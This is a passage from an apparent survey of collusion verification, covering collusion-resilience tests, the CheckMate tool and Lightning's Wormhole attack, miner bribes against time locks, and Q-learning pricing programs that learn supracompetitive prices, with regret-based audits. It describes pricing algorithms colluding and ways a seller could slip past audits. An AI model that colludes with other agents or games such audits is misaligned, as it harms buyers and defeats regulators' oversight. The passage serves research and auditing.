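*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes version 3.0 of PRISM-games, which allows simultaneous moves and random strategies. The tool can look for equilibria between two players, or two groups, whose goals differ without being directly opposed. These equilibria are subgame-perfect, and the tool selects one with the highest total payoff. The results are exact for games with a fixed number of steps and approximate for others. Two programs that negotiate independently may end up in a different equilibrium from the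 one the tool selects.

The outcome with the highest total payoff can also divide it very unequally, so later work added a fairness criterion, which minimises the difference between the players' payoffs. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, illustrate it with three cars at an intersection, where car 2's path crosses those of the other two. A car that gets through safely gains 5, and a car that yields while another goes loses 5. If all three yield, each loses 10, and cars that collide lose far more.

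| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Fairest, with independent choices | −9.3 | −9.9 | −9.3 |
| Fairest, with a shared signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cars choose independently, the fairest equilibrium is almost as bad for everybody as if all three always yielded. A shared random signal, such as a traffic light, removes the problem. Half the time car 2 gets the signal to yield, and half the time the other two do. No car gains by disobeying, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. In a negotiation, a mediator could provide the signal, for example by tossing a coin to choose which side should give way.

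## Non-collusion as resistance to joint deviation

A shared signal can help agents avoid an outcome that is bad for all of them, but agents that coordinate can also gain at someone else's expense. Suppose that in the small second-price auction the item is worth 3 to bidder 1 and 2 to bidder 2. If both bid truthfully, bidder 1 wins, pays 2 and gains 1, and bidder 2 gets nothing. Neither can do better by changing only its own bid. But if bidder 2 bids 1, the price falls to 1 and bidder 1's gain rises from 1 to 2. Bidder 1 can give half of this increase to bidder 2, so that both do better than if they had bid truthfully.

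A ring of both bidders can gain in the four of nine valuation pairs where neither valuation is 1. Its gain is the lower valuation minus 1, or 2 when both bidders value the item at 3. A proof of strategy-proofness does not rule out these gains, because it considers only changes to one bidder's report.

The seller can also collude with a bidder. If bidder 2 bids 3 at the seller's request, bidder 1 still wins because ties go to bidder 1, but it pays 3 instead of 2. The seller earns 1 more and bidder 2 loses nothing.

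### Four tests

A test for collusion starts from some prescribed behaviour, such as truthful bidding, and considers what groups of players could achieve by leaving it together. Four tests are common in the verification literature:

- strong Nash equilibrium: no group can make all its members better off while everybody else keeps to the prescribed behaviour;
- collusion resilience: no group, short of all the players, can raise the sum of its members' payoffs while everybody else keeps to the prescribed behaviour;
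- the core: no group can make all its members better off whatever everybody else does;
- strong secure equilibrium: no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members.

Of these, only collusion resilience assumes side payments. It adds up the coalition members' payoffs, which makes sense if the members can compensate each other or if one owner controls them all.

Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols*, argue for collusion resilience with two three-player games. Players 1 and 3 can each behave honestly or deviate, and player 2 has no choice to make. Everybody gets 1 unless players 1 and 3 both deviate:

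| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Players 1 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest behaviour, either game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both deviate, game A | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Both deviate, game B | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In game A, player 1 can pay player 3 enough to leave each of them with 1.5, so honest behaviour is not collusion resilient. It is still a strong Nash equilibrium, because player 3 loses by deviating if nobody compensates it. In game B, deviating lowers the pair's combined payoff, so no payment can make it worthwhile for both, and honest behaviour passes both tests. It still fails an older test called strong resilience, which requires that no member of a deviating group gains. Rain and colleagues consider this too strict, since player 3 has no reason to take part.

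### The core and the cartel

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) brings the core into rational verification. It assumes that players can make binding agreements, for example through contracts, but leaves open how those agreements are enforced. In a concurrent game, a group's success depends partly on what the outsiders do, so the classical idea of a group's worth as a single number that its members can divide as they like doesn't carry over directly. The paper therefore counts a deviation only if it benefits the members however the outsiders respond, which is the kind of guarantee that ATL's group operator expresses.

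In one round of the pricing game, this definition selects the cartel outcome, in which both sellers charge High and each earns 2. A seller that switches to Low might earn 3, but it can't be sure of more than 1, because its rival could switch too. Since the sellers also can't both earn more than 2, High, High is in the core, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Low, Low is an equilibrium but isn't in the core, because both sellers gain by agreeing on High. A regulator could use the core to predict what sellers would agree on if they could sign a contract, but a certificate that prices are in the core would not be evidence of competition.

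Requiring a deviation to succeed against every response may be too strict, since some responses would hurt the outsiders themselves. Gutierrez and colleagues also define a version in which the deviation must succeed only against credible responses, those that leave the outsiders no worse off than before the deviation. The complexity of checking ranges from PSPACE to triply exponential time, depending on the version and the question.

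### Harm without gain

In *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024) designed strong secure equilibrium for agents that may be malicious as well as selfish. In their main example, Alice, Bob and Charlie exchange items forever, and each exchange between two of them goes through the third. Alice can cheat Bob only if Charlie helps, but Bob would then stop dealing with both of them. Charlie has no reason to help, because he would lose all future exchanges with Bob and get nothing in return. The agents can therefore do without a trusted third party. This argument fails if Alice can pay Charlie more than those exchanges are worth, because strong secure equilibrium doesn't add together the payoffs of colluding agents.

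Brice and colleagues give agents yes-or-no goals, but the same test works with numerical payoffs. Truthful bidding in the second-price auction then fails the test even when only one bidder deviates. Bidder 2 can bid 1 instead of 2, which costs the seller 1 and costs bidder 2 nothing. It can also bid 3 out of spite, so that bidder 1 pays more. Brice shows that deciding whether a game has a strong secure equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is PSPACE-complete if the players' goals are parity conditions like those in the games that EVE solves.

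The next table applies all four tests to the examples so far. In the auction, the bidders' valuations are 3 and 2, and the seller is a player with no moves. The pricing game lasts one round, and the customers are treated as one player with no moves, who is worse off if both sellers charge High.

| Prescribed behaviour | Strong Nash | Collusion resilience | Core | Strong secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
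| Honest, game A | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Honest, game B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Truthful bids | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Low, Low | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| High, High | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Truthful bidding is a strong Nash equilibrium because bidder 2 can gain only by winning at a price of 1, which would leave bidder 1 with nothing. Without side payments, the ring in the opening example gives bidder 2 no benefit. The profile (High, High) fails three tests because each seller would rather undercut the other.

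### Leaving out the victim

Collusion resilience considers only groups that exclude at least one player. Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Divide and Conquer* that if all the players collude, none of them is harmed. This is reasonable only if everyone who could be harmed is a player in the model.

If the modeller leaves the customers out of the pricing game, the two sellers are the only players, so the test checks each seller alone and never the pair. Low, Low then passes, although the sellers could double their earnings by charging High together. Similarly, if the two bidders are the only players in the second-price auction, truthful bidding passes the collusion resilience test for every pair of valuations. The model must include the seller, even though the seller makes no decisions, because the ring gains at the seller's expense. A certificate of collusion resilience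 should therefore list the players.

### Auctions in first-order ATL

*Abstraction-based Verification of Infinite-state Reactive Modules* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2016) is an early attempt to verify collusion in auctions. It models the auctioneer and the bidders as small programs whose bids and valuations can be any rational numbers. Its logic, FO-ATL, adds "for every value x" and "there is a value x" to ATL, so a formula can compare a bid now with a bid later.

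They apply it to English (open ascending) auctions and to repeated sealed-bid auctions, in which the winning bid influences the next round's minimum price. The simplest collusion formula is

⟨⟨group⟩⟩ eventually (a member of the group wins).

This is much weaker than collusion resilience. If bidders in a sealed-bid auction never bid above their valuations, the formula is true for any group that includes the bidder with the highest valuation, because that bidder wins by bidding normally.

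The formula for manipulation has a similar weakness. It holds if a bidder that can win with some bid can also win with a bid below its valuation. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a valuation of 3 and a rival who bids 1 can win by bidding 2, but it gains nothing, since it pays 1 whether it bids 2 or 3. Strategy-proofness is about payoffs, which the formula leaves out. FO-ATL can compare numbers but can't add or subtract them, so it can't express a bidder's profit or a ring's total gain. Belardinelli and Lomuscio leave arithmetic to future work.

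The restriction to comparisons makes verification possible. A model with rational bids has infinitely many states, but the programs and formulas depend only on the order of the numbers, so a checker can replace the rationals with a finite set of ordered symbols, as long as there are enough for every number in use at one time. For an English auction with n bidders, 3 + 11n symbols are enough for all the formulas in the paper, which is 25 for two bidders and 113 for ten. This proves decidability but doesn't provide a practical tool. Belardinelli and Lomuscio don't report running a checker, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete even for the finite model.

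### CheckMate

The programs that come closest to testing collusion as this section defines it are for blockchain protocols. In these protocols strangers handle each other's money, and nobody can easily reverse a theft. Brugger, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *CheckMate*, present a tool that proves or refutes collusion resilience automatically. It works as follows:

1. The user describes the protocol as a game tree, with a player at each branching point and everybody's payoffs at each leaf. The user also marks the honest path, which is the course of events that the protocol intends. Payoffs can contain symbols, such as f for a fee, along with assumptions such as f > 0.
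2. CheckMate creates a yes-or-no variable for each action and requires the players' strategies to choose exactly one action at each branching point and to follow the honest path.
3. For each group and each leaf, it adds a constraint: if the outsiders' strategies allow the group to reach that leaf, the group's total payoff there must be no higher than on the honest path.
4. The solver Z3 looks for strategies that satisfy the constraints for all values of the symbols. If the right strategy depends on those values, CheckMate splits the problem into cases, such as b ≥ 0 and b < 0, and solves each one.
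5. If the property holds, CheckMate can output the strategies that prove it. If it fails, CheckMate can output the colluding group and its attack, as well as the weakest extra assumption that would make the property true.

Because payoffs are symbolic, one proof covers every account balance and fee that meets the assumptions. Brugger and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete, so it never approves an insecure game or rejects a secure one.

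CheckMate calls a protocol secure if its honest path is also weakly immune and practical. Weak immunity means that a player who follows the protocol never ends up with a loss, whatever the others do. Practicality means that the honest path is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The three properties can be proved with different strategies, as long as each strategy follows the honest path.

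The method assumes that players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, so it doesn't directly apply to sealed bids or posted prices.

### The Wormhole attack

CheckMate's clearest finding about collusion concerns the Lightning Network, which lets people make Bitcoin payments without recording each one on the blockchain. Suppose A wants to pay B 100 through three intermediaries, who each charge a fee of 1. B creates a secret and sends A a scrambled version, which lets others check the secret but not work it out. A then locks 103 for the first intermediary, who locks 102 for the second, who locks 101 for the third, who locks 100 for B. Each recipient can collect the money locked for them by presenting the secret before a deadline. When B presents it to collect 100, the third intermediary learns the secret and can use it to collect 101, which reveals it to the second intermediary, and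 so on back to A.

In the Wormhole attack, the third intermediary sends the secret straight to the first and skips the second. The first collects 103 from A, the third has paid 100 to B, and the locks in between expire. The two colluders together earn 3 instead of 2 by taking the second intermediary's fee.

With a general fee f and a small cost ε for having money locked up, CheckMate's constraint for this group and this leaf is 2f ≥ 3f − ε, which is false because ε is much smaller than f. The attack also shows why the constraint sums the group's payoffs. Without a side payment, the third intermediary loses the 100 it paid to B, so it takes part only if the first one reimburses it. A test that requires every member to gain before any side payment would therefore miss the attack.

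CheckMate also shows that no extra assumption about fees or amounts can make the protocol secure, so its structure has to change. Rain and colleagues show how to model Fulgor, a variant with such a change that prevents the attack.

The Lightning Network's procedure for closing a payment channel between two parties fares better. Rain and colleagues prove by hand that both honest ways to close the channel are secure if the balances can't change during closing and each party's balance at least covers the fee for a transaction that punishes cheating. With only two players, however, collusion resilience is the same as Nash equilibrium, so this result isn't about collusion.

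### Fifteen benchmarks

Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, rewrote the tool in C++ and tested it on 15 games. Five are models of blockchain protocols, one is an auction, two are versions of tic-tac-toe, and seven are standard problems from game theory. Nine of the games have at most 52 nodes and take about a second or less. The other six are:

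| Game | Nodes | Players | 2023 version (seconds) | 2024 version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 92 | 4 | 1.72 | 0.11 |
| Lightning, closing | 221 | 2 | 9.60 | 0.34 |
| Lightning, routing with 3 players | 21,688 | 3 | 242.54 | 6.83 |
| Lightning, unlocking with 5 players | 36,113 | 5 | 478.58 | 10.85 |
| Tic-tac-toe, without symmetric positions | 58,748 | 2 | 254.87 | 107.84 |
| Tic-tac-toe, in full | 549,946 | 2 | Over an hour | Over an hour |

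The number of nodes understates the difficulty. The closing game has only 221 nodes, but its players have about 16 trillion combinations of strategies. The number of groups also grows quickly, from 30 with five players to 1,022 with ten.

The auction is not collusion resilient because the auctioneer and one bidder can together ensure that the bidder gets the item. As with the Wormhole attack, no extra assumption about the payoffs makes it resilient.

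### Verifying a protocol in parts

The 2023 and 2024 versions of CheckMate pass the whole tree to the solver as a single problem. That problem becomes too large for protocols with millions of nodes. Bocevska and colleagues describe CheckMate2.0, which analyses subtrees separately and combines the results. If one subtree changes, CheckMate2.0 needs to re-analyse only that subtree and the parts of the tree above it.

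Combining the results requires care, because an insecure subtree can belong to a secure game, and vice versa. For instance, a group could profit greatly at a point that honest players never let it reach. A group's gain in a subtree also depends on what it would have earned on the honest path, which may lie in another part of the tree. Bocevska and colleagues prove that their method handles both complications correctly. By alternating between modelling and analysis, they verified models with over 100 million nodes.

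Bocevska (2025) points out that earlier tools also can't model outside events such as changes in exchange rates. This matters for markets, where a deviation that loses money at today's price may be profitable at tomorrow's.

Separate protocols can also interfere with each other. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, by Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025), links separate games for the application people use, the network that spreads their transactions, and the miners who decide which transactions to record. The framework treats colluders as a single player with a combined payoff. An application that is secure on its own can become insecure when its users can bribe miners.

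One such bribe exploits time locks. Suppose that Alice has until a deadline to claim some money, after which Bob can take it. Bob can offer miners a bribe to ignore Alice's claim until then. Avarikioti and colleagues assume that some miners are myopic and always take the best fee available now. If these miners have 2% of the computing power and the deadline is 144 blocks away, which is about a day on Bitcoin, the chance that none of them mines a block before the deadline is about 5%. A miner who gives up Alice's fee today is therefore unlikely to collect Bob's bribe later. They show that Alice is safe if the bribe is less than 36 times her fee.

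### A test that almost everything fails

Critics can object that hardly any useful market would be collusion resilient. Truthful bidding in the small second-price auction lacks this property, and so does the auction in CheckMate's benchmarks, under any assumptions about the payoffs.

Even a fixed price doesn't guarantee collusion resilience. Suppose a seller offers an item to bidder 1 at a price of 1, and then to bidder 2 at the same price if bidder 1 declines. If the item is worth 2 to bidder 1 and 3 to bidder 2, bidder 1 buys it and gains 1. If bidder 1 declined instead, bidder 2 would buy it and gain 2, so the bidders' total gain would be higher. This violates collusion resilience, although the seller would still receive 1 and the item would go to the bidder who values it more. A test based only on the bidders' total gain therefore doesn't separate cartels from harmless cooperation. The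 deviation doesn't violate strong secure equilibrium, because the seller is the only outsider and loses nothing.

A more practical approach is to prove either that no group of at most k players can gain, or that no group can gain more than some amount g. Brugger and colleagues' algorithm works for any property that is a linear inequality in the payoffs, so it could check both. Limiting the group size also greatly reduces the computation, since twenty players form more than a million groups but only 190 pairs.

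In the small second-price auction, the most that any pair among the seller and the two bidders can gain by jointly deviating from truthful bidding is 2. If the seller sets a minimum price of 2 and an unsold item is worth nothing to it, this maximum falls to 1. The bidders can no longer push the price down to 1, and the seller and a bidder have less room to push it up. However, the item stays unsold when both bidders value it at 1. A designer can weigh that drawback against the smaller maximum gain from collusion, which wouldn't be possible with only a pass-or-fail result. Avarikioti and colleagues' figure of 36 times the fee is useful in the same way, because users can work out from it how much money a time lock can protect.

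Both kinds of limit can mislead. A limit on group size assumes that the auctioneer can count the bidders, but one owner may run several bidding programs under different names. A limit on gain usually applies to a single auction, but a ring that gains one cent in each of a million auctions a day makes $10,000 a day, which may more than cover its running costs.

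## Non-collusion in repeated pricing

Tests of collusion resilience need some prescribed behaviour to start from, but nobody prescribes prices to competing sellers. Anyone who suspects two pricing programs of collusion must therefore first decide what to look for. Researchers use three definitions:

- prices are supracompetitive, meaning higher than they would be in a one-shot equilibrium;
- a reward-punishment scheme holds prices up, so that a seller who undercuts loses more from its rival's response than it gains;
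- a seller's calibrated regret is not low, meaning that it could have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing each price it charged with some other price.

Investigators can check whether prices are above the competitive level if they have price records and can estimate the competitive price. To find a reward-punishment scheme, they need access to the pricing programs, because the scheme depends on how the programs would respond to price cuts that may never occur. They can estimate regret from one seller's records.

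The usual scale for supracompetitive prices puts the one-shot equilibrium at 0 and the monopoly outcome at 1. In the pricing game, sellers who always price Low score 0, sellers who always price High score 1, and sellers who take turns undercutting each other score 0.5.

Many economists think high prices alone are not collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) write that collusion is "not simply a synonym of high prices". If two crude programs always charge High, either owner could raise its profit from 2 to 3 per round by switching to Low. Calvano and colleagues expect owners to abandon programs that optimise so badly, so they worry more about high prices that neither seller wants to undercut.

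Threats can also exist where prices are low, and someone who observed only those prices would see no sign of them. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies a game with two sellers, three prices and a memory of one round, which has nine states and 101 equilibria. In 28 of these equilibria, the largest group of starting states leads to permanently competitive prices. But in 27 of those 28, sellers who started at a higher price would keep charging it, because any undercut would bring permanently low prices.

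Punishment is also hard to recognise. In the pricing game, a seller that answers Low with Low earns 1 instead of 0, so any selfish seller would want to do the same. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, therefore treats punishment as strong evidence that firms are trying to collude tacitly only if it lowers the punisher's own short-term profit. Without such punishment, he suggests looking for other signs, such as sellers who pass up obvious short-term gains from cutting prices.

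### When a threat deters undercutting

With long-run average payoffs, the extra profit from one round of undercutting counts for nothing. Suppose instead that a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both sellers use the "grim trigger" strategy, charging High until somebody charges Low and Low for ever after that. A seller that keeps to High gets

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

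A seller that undercuts gets 3 once. Its rival then charges Low for ever, so the best it can do is charge Low too, for a total of

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping to High is at least as good as undercutting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, High is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 12. At δ = 0.4, High is worth 3.33 and undercutting is worth 3.67.

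This calculation covers only one rival program. For any other fixed program with finitely many states, a computer can search all possible plans for the best response, using a graph in which each arrow stands for a price and carries a payoff. The value V of each state is the highest total obtainable from there, and it satisfies

V(state) = max over prices of [payoff now + δ × V(next state)].

Dynamic programming solves these equations. If the seller's own program earns V from the state where play has settled, no deviation would earn the seller more. Otherwise, the gain from the best deviation is V minus what the program earns from that state.

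For example, suppose that seller 1 always charges High. Seller 2 also charges High, but it answers an undercut with one round of Low and then returns to High whatever seller 1 did in the meantime. With δ = 0.6, seller 1's options include:

| Seller 1's plan | Payoffs | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always High | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 5 |
| Low once, then always High | 3, 0, 2, 2, … | 4.8 |
| Always Low | 3, 1, 3, 1, … | 5.625 |

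A single undercut doesn't raise seller 1's profit, but only because seller 1 goes back to High just as seller 2 charges Low. Seller 1's best response is to always charge Low, which earns 12.5% more than always charging High. Someone who tested only the single undercut would wrongly conclude that seller 2's threat deters undercutting.

### The Q-learning experiments

Calvano and colleagues started much of the current debate by showing that simple programs can arrive at high prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and price. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state. After every round, the program updates one entry:

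new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next state).

The learning rate α determines how fast new experience replaces old. At first the program mostly charges random prices, and over time it increasingly charges the price with the highest entry.

In the main experiment, two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so each program's table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. Each of the 1,000 sessions ran until neither program's choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. The programs had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through prices, yet their profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The figure was between 70% and 90% for all the learning settings tried. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

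To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut for a single round and then let both continue as they had learned. The rival cut its price, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. High prices also largely disappeared when the programs cared little about the future. At δ = 0.35, profits were only 16% of the way to the monopoly level. (In this market, the grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices if δ is at least about 0.4.)

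### An exact audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market and trained 1,024 pairs of programs. They then switched off learning, so that each program became a fixed table they could analyse exactly. Prices averaged 0.67 on the scale from competitive to monopoly. Forcing one program to undercut the other had the familiar effect. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and play returned to its old pattern in 1,006.

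They next computed each program's best response to its frozen partner, using dynamic programming on the 225 states with δ = 0.95. The one-round undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%, but the best deviation raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were playing a best response, and both programs were doing so in only one pair. As in the small example, the programs generally deter a one-round undercut but not a well-planned deviation.

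This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who report that both programs played best responses on the path of play in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only deviations that change one price on that path and then return to the old policy. Such a check can miss profitable plans. In the small example, seller 1 loses by undercutting once and returning to High, and its mistake is off the path, where it charges High against Low. Calvano and colleagues describe their check as a comparison with best responses, but they also mention solving a system of linear equations. This fits the narrower reading, because the equations for a full best response contain a maximum and are not linear.

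Training might also explain part of the difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million rounds instead of waiting for the policies to settle. When they trained five more pairs with the original stopping rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

### Punishment or a mechanical return?

If deviating would pay, the drop in prices after an undercut needs another explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the frozen programs simply return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Several of their tests support this:

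- When they forced one program to raise its price instead of cutting it, the rival's price still fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- In 914 pairs, all 225 states lead to the same final price pair or cycle, so play must return there whatever disturbed it.
- When they matched each program with a grim trigger that started out cooperating, 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds and so set off the permanent punishment.

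Hand-written grim-trigger and forgiving punishment rules fit in a table the same size as the programs', so the programs could have represented such rules but did not learn them.

A response to price increases is weak evidence on its own, since a punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price. Calvano and colleagues also considered a mechanical return and thought it unlikely, because after a small undercut both prices fell below the initial cut before recovering. But a fixed table can send prices almost anywhere before they return, so this pattern doesn't rule out a mechanical return. The best-response calculation is more informative because it directly tests whether the rival's reaction makes deviating unprofitable.

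The programs miss the profitable deviations because they visit fewer and fewer states as experimentation fades. Their table entries for other states are based on a handful of early samples, so they never learn that a longer deviation would be profitable.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a less demanding audit that uses only the shape of the graph formed by two frozen policies. They argue that under a collusive scheme, many states should lead back to the usual prices through a few punishment states. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, three measures of this shape had absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 with the profit scale. An auditor could compute these measures without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high. They could help a regulator choose which markets to investigate, but a correlation with profits doesn't establish that undercutting would be unprofitable for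 a particular pair.

### Coordination that belongs to a pair

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched frozen programs from different training runs. Across 2,000 such matchings, the average price level fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134 on the scale. It fell just as far when the two programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Each program had learned to coordinate with its own training partner, and that ability did not carry over to programs from other runs. Examining one seller at a time can therefore miss coordination that is visible only in joint behaviour.

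Breaking up pairs of programs may not keep prices down for long if they can still learn. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched programs with learning switched on, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. The 80% drop is for programs with learning switched off, and it comes from one simulated market and one type of learning program.

### A more advanced learner

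Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic programs in a similar market. These programs use neural networks to choose prices and estimate future profits, and they can charge any price within a range. They needed about 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly price changes, instead of roughly a million rounds. In 100 runs, average profits reached about 30% of the way to the monopoly level, much less than with Q-learning.

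Frick froze the programs and forced each in turn to undercut for one round. In 36% of these tests, the rival's response made the undercut unprofitable. The abstract reports this as a share of simulations, but the underlying table counts each run's two programs separately.

| | Calvano and colleagues | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Frick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Table with 15 prices | Table with 15 prices | Neural network, continuous prices |
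| One-round undercut unprofitable | Over 95% of cases | 92% of pairs | 36% of tests |
| Longer deviations | Five rounds, with a similar price pattern | All plans; the best gains 17.5% on average | Five rounds; 83% of the unprofitable deviations stay unprofitable |

Frick's 36% is comparable with the 92% because both come from the one-round test. Frick's study has no figure comparable with the 17.5%. Even when a program passes the one-round test there, a better plan may exist, as it did for most of the Q-learning programs. Prices in Frick's study are continuous, so finding that plan would require an approximation, such as a fine grid of prices.

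In Frick's tests, undercutting that raised profits typically did so by only hundredths of a percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17.5%, which comes from a deviation that can continue for ever. Frick's table averages the effect of one round of undercutting over 100 rounds, so a 3% gain in that round with no later consequences would appear as 0.03%.

Passing the one-round test is also not a sign of collusion unless prices are high, because undercutting is unprofitable in a one-shot equilibrium even if nobody punishes it. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of the undercuts were already unprofitable.

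### Auditing a seller's records

Both types of deviation test require access to the programs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical audit of the data that one seller's program collects while it is in use. They define a seller as non-colluding if its calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, approaches 0 over time. Over T rounds, this regret is

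max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)], with uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p).

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, c is its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example every 0.66 with 0.60.

In the pricing game, replacing High with Low always earns the seller 1 more, whatever its rival charged. A seller's calibrated regret is therefore the share of rounds in which it charged High. With δ = 0.6, the regret test and the best-response test compare as follows:

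| Seller 1's program | Seller 2's program | Lasting prices | Is seller 1's program a best response? | Seller 1's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always High | Always High | High | No | 1 |
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | High | Yes | 1 |
| Always Low | High at first, then copy seller 1 | Low | No | 0 |
| Always Low | Always Low | Low | Yes | 0 |

The grim trigger is a best response but has high regret, because regret is calculated with the rival's recorded prices held fixed, which leaves out retaliation. Hartline and colleagues intend this, since they regard equilibria that rest on threats of retaliation as collusive. In the third row, seller 1 competes as hard as it can and has no regret, although it could earn more by cooperating with the copying program. A regulator who used only the best-response test would approve the grim triggers and reject this competitive seller.

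*External regret*, a weaker measure, compares the seller's profit only with that of the best single price. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which external regret misses collusion. The sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less, and charges 0.30 to those buyers and 0.66 to everyone else. No single price would earn Seller 1 more, so its external regret is not positive. But it would gain by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

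A seller can meet the calibrated standard whatever its rivals do, because known learning algorithms drive this regret towards 0 in any market. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that programs can fail the standard by making statistical mistakes as well as by learning collusive strategies. Hartline and colleagues consider it acceptable that some sellers will fail through incompetence, because good algorithms are readily available.

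### The transcript and the sample

The regret formula depends on what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. For the auditor to estimate this, the seller must keep a transcript that records, for each round, the probability its program gave each possible price, the price it posted, and the quantity it sold. If the program posts a price with probability 0.1 and makes a sale, the auditor counts it as ten sales at that price. In rounds when the program posts another price, the auditor counts no sales at this one. These estimates are wrong in any one round but correct on average.

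The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and passes the seller if the result is at most 2r, where r is the target. A seller with regret of at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one with regret of at least 2r fails with the same probability, provided the number of rounds is at least

2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/q + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, and q is the smallest probability with which the program posts any price. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, an error probability of 5% and a q of 0.001, the formula gives about 665 billion rounds. Raising q to 0.01 reduces this to about 6.8 billion, but posting so many random prices could cost the seller up to 0.1 per round, twice the target. The number of rounds the formula gives is always enough, but fewer may be enough in practice.

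The original audit also requires every price to have a positive probability in every round, which rules out many competitive programs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For a price with zero probability in a round, the refined audit assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. Since demand doesn't rise with price, this is the estimated demand at the next lower price in use, or the whole market if no lower price is in use. The sample formula stays the same, except that q now covers only the prices in use. If each of these has a probability of at least 0.2, about 24 million rounds are enough in the example.

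The seller still has to try some low prices. Suppose its cost is 0.1 and it always charges the competitive price of 0.50, earning 0.159 per round. If 0.45 is also a possible price, the audit assumes the seller could have sold to everyone at 0.45 and earned 0.35. Its regret is then at least 0.19, so it fails the audit even though it is competing. Hartline and colleagues place the burden of proof on the seller, and they recommend the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent transactions.

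### Unknown costs

A regulator often doesn't know a seller's cost, and a price that looks collusive if that cost is low may be competitive if it is high. The audit therefore considers a range of plausible costs and uses the one that gives the lowest regret.

Hartline and colleagues show in the 2025 paper how uncertainty about a seller's cost can hide high prices. They ran 100 simulations, each a million rounds long, of two Q-learning programs with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. In most runs, the programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, seller 1 fails the test if the regulator knows its cost and passes if the plausible range extends to 0.3. Nobody had entered a false cost into the program. The regulator would have to investigate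 the business to narrow the range.

The audit also examines only the record a program produces, not the program itself. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program therefore passes if the coin selects the competitive one.

### One low-regret seller is not enough

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high without threats from either seller, even when one uses a learning program with low calibrated regret. The other seller then chooses a fixed probability distribution over prices and ignores everything the first seller does, so it can't punish the first seller.

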